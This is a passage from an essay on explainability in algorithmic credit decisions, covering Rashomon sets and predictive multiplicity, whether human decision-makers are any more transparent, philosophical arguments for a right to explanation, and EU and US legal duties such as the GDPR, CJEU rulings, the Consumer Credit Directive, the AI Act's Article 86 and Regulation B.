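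Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out when a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model. Suppose that 1 percent of the models in a complex class are good, and that the simple models are a random draw from that class. The chance that n simple models include at least one good one is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 models and over 99 percent for 500. If only 0.1 percent of the complex class is good, reaching the same chance takes about ten times as many simple models.

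Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random draw, so they also give more realistic conditions. The set of good models has to be large, every model in the complex class must have a simple model close to it, and the measure of error must be smooth, so that a small change in the predictions changes the error only a little. The second condition fails, for example, if the effect of a missed payment depends on a borrower's debt, because no points score that adds the two separately will come close to the right model for all borrowers.

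Nobody can fully check these conditions in advance, because they concern errors on cases the lender has not seen yet. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign that the conditions hold: several different learning methods perform about equally well on the same data. The Broward County results appear to show this pattern.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer a reason why the effect should be common in data about people. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that are missing from the data, such as an illness next year. The more the outcomes depend on chance, the more a flexible model will learn accidents of its training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts who notice this problem move to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. Semenova and colleagues observed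 this larger fraction in 19 data sets and proved the result for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added errors to the outcomes in real data, the standard method of choosing a tree's size produced smaller trees.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Models in the same Rashomon set can be equally accurate and still decide the same person's case differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a fifth applicant has an income of €10,000, debts of €10,000 and no missed payments. The toy network gives a score of 0, so the lender refuses the loan. The points score gives 2, which is enough for approval.

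Equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Two models that are each wrong about 20 applicants in 100 can disagree on as many as 40, if they are wrong about different people. COMPAS and the pooled lay people were about equally accurate, but according to Dartmouth College they agreed on only 69.2 percent of the defendants.

Noisier outcomes make this worse, because good models then tend to differ more in their predictions, as Semenova and colleagues found. The same noise that makes a simple model likely to exist therefore also makes the choice of model more arbitrary for the people it affects. An interpretable model lets a loan applicant see which rule the lender chose, but the choice can still be arbitrary, since several points tables may be equally good. If an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the applicant may have grounds to ask the lender to reverse its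 decision.

Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. A lender could also choose the one that treats groups of applicants most equally, without losing accuracy. But a lender that trains only one network makes that choice without looking at the alternatives.

### Newer comparisons on tables and credit data

In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on these data. Her team submitted one and won a prize, although the organisers had not asked for any. It was an additive model, which in the simplest case has the form

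score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments)

Each f is a curve that a reader can look at on its own. SCHUFA's points table works the same way, with steps instead of curves. An additive model can fit curved relationships, which a plain weighted sum cannot, but it captures an interaction between two features only if its developers add a term for that pair.

More recent findings are mixed. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran a broader comparison of accuracy. Boosted trees remained strong, and neural networks caught up with them when they had more computing time and the researchers combined several into one predictor. Tabular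 foundation models did best on smaller tables. All three kinds of model are hard or impossible for a person to follow.

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables. One example is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained on millions of artificial tables and described in 2025 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. A lender gives it the records of past borrowers and a new applicant's features, and it returns a prediction without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees. Its inferences about this lender's borrowers exist only in its activations, so an examiner would learn nothing about those borrowers by studying the weights.

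These contests rank methods across many kinds of data, so their results don't show how much a lender would gain on its own loans. Even a small gain can be valuable. If a lender makes a million loans and a better model prevents one default per thousand, at €5,000 each, the lender saves €5 million. A study of a few thousand borrowers could miss a difference of that size and report "no significant difference".

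Lenders may also be moving away from the kind of data on which Rudin's case is strongest. Nubank's network, for example, takes customers' individual transactions as input. A points table can use a pattern in those transactions only if someone has thought of it and turned it into a feature.

### Images, speech and language

No model as simple as a points table comes near the accuracy of deep networks at recognising images, transcribing speech or producing text. In a photograph, a single pixel has no fixed meaning, because the same bird can appear anywhere and in any light. The network therefore has to build its own features from the pixels, and people find these features hard to interpret.

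Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains here, but thinks engineers can still make part of the network readable. Her colleagues built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might match the head to the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow and the throat to another sparrow's throat, then add up the similarities. She reports that such networks have so far been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. A reader can see which comparisons decided the result, and these comparisons are part of the calculation. But many layers of ordinary network compute the similarities, so the reader cannot see why two patches of feathers count as alike, and the network is much less transparent than the three-rule list.

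### Simple models can be hard to understand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton questions whether simple types of model deserve to be called interpretable at all. He separates several meanings of the word, including that a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time and that each part has a meaning people can understand. A small neural network may pass the first test, while a linear model with thousands of features fails it. The toy loan network has eleven weights, while Burrell's spam filter, which only adds, has 1,899.

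Lipton also warns that a weight can be easy to read and still mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. If it leaves these out, vaccination may seem to raise the risk, because doctors vaccinate frail people more often.

Rudin later accepted part of this when she wrote that interpretability has no single definition and that models for tabular data usually need to be short as well as simple in form. The warning about weights applies even to very short models. Angelino and colleagues state that their rule lists predict outcomes but do not identify causes. Their list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested and that a woman of the same age with the same record will not. The difference in treatment is visible in the rule, but a court would still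 have to decide whether that is allowed.

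## Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

Without a model, a person such as a loan officer or judge usually makes the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque systems overestimate how transparent such people are. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can inspect the mental processes that led to it, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues therefore suspect that many calls for explainable AI apply a double standard.

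One of their targets is a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this requirement delayed the use of deep networks. Nobody holds judges to this standard. In common-law countries, appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A judge may also settle on a fair outcome first and look for precedents afterwards.

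Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation but disagree with the committee about what an explanation should contain. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that behaviour can be explained by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on a Saturday because she is saving for a home, her friends learn nothing useful from an account of her neurons. Similarly, a customer who pays too much for car insurance doesn't need the model's weights, but does need to know that driving at night counted against them and that they would have got the cheapest rate if they had done 10 percent or less of their driving at night.

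This is a good answer to anyone who would require a bank to explain every weight in a network before using it. But it assumes that a short explanation of a network's decision can be about as accurate as a loan officer's explanation of their own, so it matters how accurate loan officers' explanations are.

### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had made a difference when the interviewer asked about it directly.

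Another of their experiments is more like a job interview. Students watched a film of a teacher with a European accent, who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of the others found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said that these traits were part of the reason they disliked him, but in fact their dislike of him had made the traits irritating. An employer could sincerely make the same mistake when explaining why they rejected a candidate.

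Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their choices. They work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, and they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. A loan officer who refuses someone over a missed payment will say so. An officer who was put off by the applicant's clothes may also blame the missed payment, and believe it. Such a report resembles a post-hoc explanation of a model. (Language models' accounts of their own reasoning raise a similar doubt.)

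The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed a related experiment and found clear signs that the participants had some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced her. That may support trust in introspection, but it does little to help a refused applicant who wants to know whether their accent influenced the loan officer.

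The strongest evidence that people can report how they make decisions comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Americans made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine respects, such as size or quality of the plot, and then reported how much each had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. Other people who had seen all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, did worse at guessing that participant's weights. Participants were less accurate at reporting which mental shortcuts they had used.

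People can therefore have a fair idea of how they weigh factors set out in front of them, as in a loan file. The study is less informative about prejudice, because a loan officer who dislikes foreigners has a strong reason to deny it, perhaps even to themselves, while someone choosing a holiday home has no reason to hide a liking for large kitchens. The double-standard objection is strongest for this kind of hidden influence.

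### Running the decision again

A model may also be easier to investigate for hidden prejudice than a person. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) start from how hard it is to prove that people discriminate. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in the name. Those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls for interview. This is good evidence that employers discriminated, but it does not establish why a particular manager rejected a particular person.

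If asked what they would have done had the candidate been a man, the manager can only guess. Statistics may not help either, because a firm that has hired ten people for a job in five years, with twenty qualifications that might matter, has too few cases to compare. With a stored model, an examiner can change one feature of an application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, and can repeat this for every applicant.

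Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code, but they argue that an examiner can still find discrimination by testing the model and studying how its developers built it. They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the program that produces the screener from past cases. Running an application again tests only the screener, so it would have missed the bias in the hospital score, which came from the trainer's target. The developers did have to specify that target, whereas a manager who hires "good workers" may never have decided what that means.

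All this depends on someone keeping the data and the code and letting outsiders examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their argument also does not fit systems that change constantly, such as Google's search engine, because the company may not have kept the version that produced a given result. They are more optimistic about algorithms than Pasquale, but their argument supports his demand for access.

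### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a stricter standard for machines than for people. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the wrong angle to an automatic system, which then pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can change a machine's design much more easily than a brain's, and are therefore more responsible for it.

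This is convincing for debugging and accident investigations. But investigators could find the fault in Boeing's system by studying its rules, because people had written them. A large network may contain an equally bad dependence that nobody would recognise by studying its weights.

Their second argument is that such a network may rely on features for which people have no concept, such as a complicated combination of pixel colours in an image classifier. No statement about its "reasons" would then be both familiar and true, so the everyday explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend may not be available. It is unclear how often this happens in credit scoring, where many features, such as income and missed payments, already mean something to people. Zerilli later maintained in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that everyday reasons are often enough, but allowed that some cases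 require deeper explanations.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but still argues that they should be more transparent. He argues that human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, and that we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems are trained on different data for different goals, and they change quickly. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, while a network's racism might take new forms and be hidden in new ways. This is a good reason for caution with a new kind of model. I think it supports thorough testing more than it supports giving each applicant an explanation, and the argument should become weaker as people gain experience with a type of model.

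A model can also affect many more people than a loan officer. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse a fifth of good applicants. If they judge independently, all three will refuse only 0.8 percent of good applicants. If they use the same model, all three will refuse the same 20 percent. Zerilli and colleagues anticipate this argument from scale and reply that a supreme court's rulings also affect everyone, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. But a supreme court publishes its reasons at length. And by their own rule, a network that helps decide credit for 100 million people, as Nubank's does, needs much closer scrutiny than one loan officer, so the argument from scale succeeds without a double standard.

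They also discuss the fact that a human official risks dismissal or disgrace, while a machine does not. In their view, sanctions exist to correct bad motives, which machines don't have. That deals with incentives, but applicants also need someone to talk to. An applicant can ask a loan officer, "Did you notice the letter from my new employer?" Even if the officer's memory of the decision is unreliable, the officer can read the letter now and reconsider. A bank that uses a model can offer the same chance if it employs someone with the authority to overrule the score.

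Uwe Peters points out another difference in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022). People who give a reason for a decision often feel bound by it afterwards. A loan officer who has refused one customer over a missed payment will find it awkward to approve a friend with the same record. Generating an explanation for a model's decision has no such effect on the model's next one. But the lender can commit itself to the reasons it gives, as Goldman Sachs did for applicants who completed the Apple Card programme.

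### What do decision-makers owe the people they judge?

Some philosophers argue that people have a claim to explanations whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 defence of a right to explanation appeals to "informed self-advocacy", the ability to pursue one's interests within institutions and to object when they treat one badly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote 2026) connects informed self-advocacy with both recourse and contestation.

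Vredenburgh's argument supports telling people the main rules and factors, which is much less than the House of Lords committee wanted. Huang and Grote report the objection that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of a model correctly. This is probably true of many explanations, but people can get help, as some did by taking their SCHUFA scores to consumer advice centres.

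Seth Lazar (2024) is more concerned with legitimate authority. He argues that those with power over others must be able to show the whole political community that they use it properly. If a tax office lets a network choose whom to investigate, it owes citizens an account even if none of the people investigated complains. The argument is strongest for governments and for platforms that govern much of public debate, and harder to apply to a small lender whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

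David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them proper consideration, which includes having good grounds for thinking that the decision responds to the relevant facts. On this account, a loan officer who follows a score without any idea whether it reflects the ability to repay wrongs the applicant, even if the score is right. The officer therefore needs to understand the score at least as much as the applicant does. Good evidence from tests might meet part of the officer's duty.

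According to Huang and Grote, critics of a right to explanation, including Elanor Taylor (2024) and Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025), object that it would demand far more transparency than is usual in service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. Taylor also doubts that explanations of algorithms identify what made the difference to a decision.

An employer who rejects 200 applicants by hand typically sends them all the same short letter. If the employer owed them reasons only when it used a model, it could avoid the duty by going back to hunches, and the applicants would be no better off. This is a strong objection to a right to explanation that covers only algorithmic decisions, but a weaker objection to requiring explanations in general, because the short letter may itself be unfair.

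Some institutions already have to give reasons for their decisions. Judges write judgments, and US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were refused credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Müller notes that we expect more justification when more is at stake and the law often spells out these expectations. The critics' comparison therefore works well for film recommendations, less well for hiring, and hardly at all for courts and credit.

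### Can a good track record replace an explanation?

In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London argued that patients should care more about a diagnostic system's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and patients had good reason to take it. In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued for a related view called "computational reliabilism". As Doboszewski and Elder describe it, people may believe the results of an opaque system if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

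Refusing to use a reliable system can do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York courts could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people before trial, with no increase in crime, if an algorithm helped them identify the riskiest defendants. But somebody has to establish that a system is more accurate. The Psychologist reported on a team that warned against stricter transparency standards for "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms, and stressed that the claim of greater accuracy needs clear evidence in fields such as hiring and health care.

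The evidence can also go out of date. Huang and Grote explain that test results predict a model's performance well only under certain conditions, one of which is that the people it will judge resemble those in the test data. Suppose a model misjudges 10 percent of applicants with permanent jobs and 40 percent of the self-employed. If nine in ten applicants have permanent jobs and the rest are self-employed, it misjudges 13 percent overall. If the self-employed come to make up half of all applicants, that figure rises to 25 percent, even though neither the model nor anyone's behavior has changed.

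Borrowers' behaviour may also change in a recession. Those who used to repay may start to default, and the lender will notice only months later, when the payments stop. An analyst using a points table can ask in advance whether, say, a long-held bank account will still be a good sign, but one using an opaque network may not know which assumptions to question. Huang and Grote cite some researchers who think other safeguards are more efficient than explanations, such as preparing the data better or having software flag applicants who differ from those in the training data. Flagging should catch an influx of self-employed applicants, but it won't catch people who can no longer repay yet look just like earlier borrowers on paper.

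Medicine also has drug trials, which compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. Lenders usually lack such a comparison. To make one, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and accept the losses.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues, to those who care only about accuracy, that even a model with an excellent and current record may lead to worse decisions when a person has the final say. A loan officer who cannot see why the model rejected someone has little basis for deciding when to overrule it, and may do so in the wrong cases. The paper also argues that accountability and contestation help improve a system over time, and that explanations help people make the right changes.

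A track record describes a model's decisions as a whole. It can help a bank justify using the model, and it gives a regulator something to check. But if the model is right about 95 applicants in 100, the other five cannot use that figure to show that it misjudged them.

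## What explanation does the law require?

An applicant who thinks a lender misjudged them needs to know how it reached its decision. Their right to find out depends on where they live, what they applied for and, in some cases, how much of the decision a person made. American credit law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. European law now requires more detail, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it required an explanation at all.

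### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

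The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, not in either article. The recital is part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the law but which creates no duties of its own.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. The lawmakers had considered an explicit right but left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14, which tell companies what to disclose when they obtain someone's data, use the same words about "logic" as Article 15. At that point there is usually no decision to explain, so the words can only refer to how the system works in general. On this reading, the toy lender would have to tell applicants that it considers income, debt and missed payments, but not that it had refused a particular applicant because of one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues called this a "right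 to be informed" and accepted that courts might later strengthen it.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that the system can be separated from the individual case, since anyone who knows exactly how a model works can apply it to one person's data. That is true of the toy network, but the weights of a network as large as Nubank's would not reveal the reason for a customer's score.

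National courts leaned towards the narrower reading. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases.

### Who has to explain a credit score?

The first major ruling in this area from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

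OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. When the commissioner took no action against SCHUFA, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had decided nothing. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not have the information. This can happen even with a simple formula if one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

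In December 2023 the CJEU closed most of this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The ruling did not set a threshold for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with a low score clearly does so. If loan officers read the files and refuse 60, it is much less clear that the bank draws strongly on the score. Applicants cannot know these figures, so they may not be able to tell whether they have a right to an explanation of the score.

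The CJEU also left open whether German law validly authorised such scoring and sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

### A contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling established who may have to explain a score, but not what the explanation must contain. The CJEU answered that question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit as insufficient.

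According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision. This goes well beyond the general description that Wachter and colleagues thought the text required, and comes close to what Selbst and Powles had argued for.

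Handing over the algorithm does not meet this duty, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but they did not require it.

The toy lender could answer its refused applicant, who has an income of €30,000, debts of €20,000 and one missed payment, in several ways:

| Answer | Would it probably be enough? |
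|---|---|
| "We assess your financial situation using modern statistical methods." | No. It does not identify the data or how the lender used them. |
| The three formulas, with all eleven weights | No. Most applicants could not work out what they mean. |
| "We used your income, your debts and your record of one missed payment. With debts as high as yours, a missed payment lowers the score sharply. We would have approved the loan if you had missed no payment, if your debts had been about €13,300 or less, or if your income had been at least €50,000." | Probably. It covers the data, their use and the changes that would have mattered. |

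The third answer reveals something about the formula, and a competitor who collected enough such letters could reconstruct much of it. Dun & Bradstreet's case therefore also raised the question of trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This resembles Pasquale's "qualified transparency", except that an individual's request starts the process.

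A country's law may not exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act contained such a rule, which is incompatible with EU law according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association that represents credit agencies about the ruling.

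Enforcing the right is slow. The Austrian customer had already won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and the CJEU became involved only because the court enforcing that judgment did not know what the company had to disclose. In OQ's case, more than five years passed between her complaint and the CJEU's ruling. Few people would pursue a case this far over a phone contract, so most of the benefit will probably come from companies changing their standard letters.

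The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. After the EU amended its AI law in July 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the GDPR changes.

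### New rules for consumer credit

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, sets a more specific rule for most personal loans. Article 18(8) lets a consumer ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

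The right exists whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Górski points out that this condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's "solely". A lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each score, and the applicant does not have to find out how strongly the bank relied on SCHUFA. The request goes to the lender, so a lender that buys its scores will have to get enough information from the supplier to answer it.

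Górski finds the content of the right much less clear. "Logic" might mean anything from a list of the data the lender used to a full mathematical description. Because the wording closely resembles the GDPR's, courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The right to a review may be more valuable than the explanation, especially to an applicant whose file contains errors.

The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. That may give a borrower grounds to object to a rule like CompuCredit's, which penalised people for seeing a marriage counsellor, even if the rule predicts defaults well. But the directive does not cover mortgages or loans over €100,000.

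### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation that covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III, including hiring, education, migration and access to essential services as well as credit scoring. Article 86, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies when an organisation uses a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

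A rejected job applicant could learn, for instance, that software ranked the applications, that a recruiter read only the top fifty, and that theirs came eightieth because it did not mention a required certificate. The GDPR might not help this applicant, because the company could argue that the recruiter made the decision. The AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it may not cover a rule that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data.

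Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans. But if a loan officer weighs a model's score against other evidence and then refuses someone a mortgage, that person may have no equivalent right under the directive or the GDPR, and Article 86 could still help them.

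It is hard to say whether the right exists yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended Article 113 defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the amendment did not change this date.

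People may not yet be able to use the right in Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) therefore conclude in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that in practice the right follows the later timetable.

The second reason is the exemption for older systems in Article 111. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only once they significantly change the system's design. Read literally, this exempts them from Article 86 too. A bank could introduce a model in November 2027 and perhaps use it for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been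 published* (2026), one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

The delay also affects what organisations know about the systems they buy. Article 13 of the Act, one of the postponed provisions, will require suppliers to give customers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Until it applies, a bank or employer that has to explain a decision may depend on whatever information its contract with the supplier provides.

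### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

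The reasons a lender gives must be the ones that actually counted, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. But they can be very short. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant has not lived at the address long enough. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

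For lenders that use a points score, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods produce different results:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
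|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Length of banking history | 20 | 35 | 42 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 20 points short on missed payments and 15 on banking history, so missed payments come first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15 and 22 points, so banking history comes first. Both answers are correct and lawful, but an applicant who can fix only one thing would want to know which comparison the lender used.

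Lenders may use other methods if the results are substantially similar, and lenders with more complex models have to use one. The toy network does not assign separate points to debt and missed payments, so the lender would probably name both in its letter.

A lender that uses a large network may not know the reasons for its decisions. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took the position that lenders may not use a model if this means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding the model is no excuse. This removes the incentive to escape the duty by choosing a model the lender cannot explain. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. If a card company cut someone's limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing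 history" would probably be too vague. Under that reading, CompuCredit's customers might have learned that marriage counselling counted against them.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. The circulars only interpreted that duty, and a court could reach the same interpretation without them. But without an official warning that a model's complexity is no defence, lenders may be more willing to risk using models they cannot explain.

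The American duty is also narrower than the European ones in other ways. Regulation B does not entitle applicants to have a person reconsider the decision. The separate Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them dispute errors in their credit file but not the scoring formula, the gap Citron and Pasquale complained about.

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI decisions, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, combined the American duty to give reasons with some of the European rights. People who received an unfavourable decision would learn the principal reasons, including how far the AI system had contributed. They could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed the act from February to June 2026. A newer law, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027, so descriptions of the 2024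 act no longer reliably show what people in Colorado can demand.

### Usable accounts instead of open weights

The main rules differ in what sets them off and in what people can do with the answer:

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can learn | How they can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has serious effects | Which data counted and how, and the procedure actually applied | Human intervention and contestation, if the company relies on a contract or consent |
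| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The logic, risks and effects of the processing | Review of the assessment and the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects is based on the output of a high-risk system | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to a supervisory authority under Article 85 |
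| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons | No right to a review |

These rules would have done little for Foundem. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and Annex III does not list search rankings. The European rights are also of limited use to people who do not know they have been scored, because they usually have to ask for an explanation.

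None of the rules entitles an applicant to a model's weights, but supervisors can demand more. Górski notes that market surveillance authorities can obtain source code under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, and the July 2026 amendment lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them. The law therefore mostly requires information that each audience can use.

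A lender can also satisfy these rules without justifying its formula. German law comes closest to requiring a justification. Under section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the provision at issue in OQ's case, anyone who uses a score must be able to demonstrate, by a recognised statistical method, that the data are relevant to the behaviour the score predicts, though a formula can meet this test and still be unfair. The section also forbids scores based only on a person's address.

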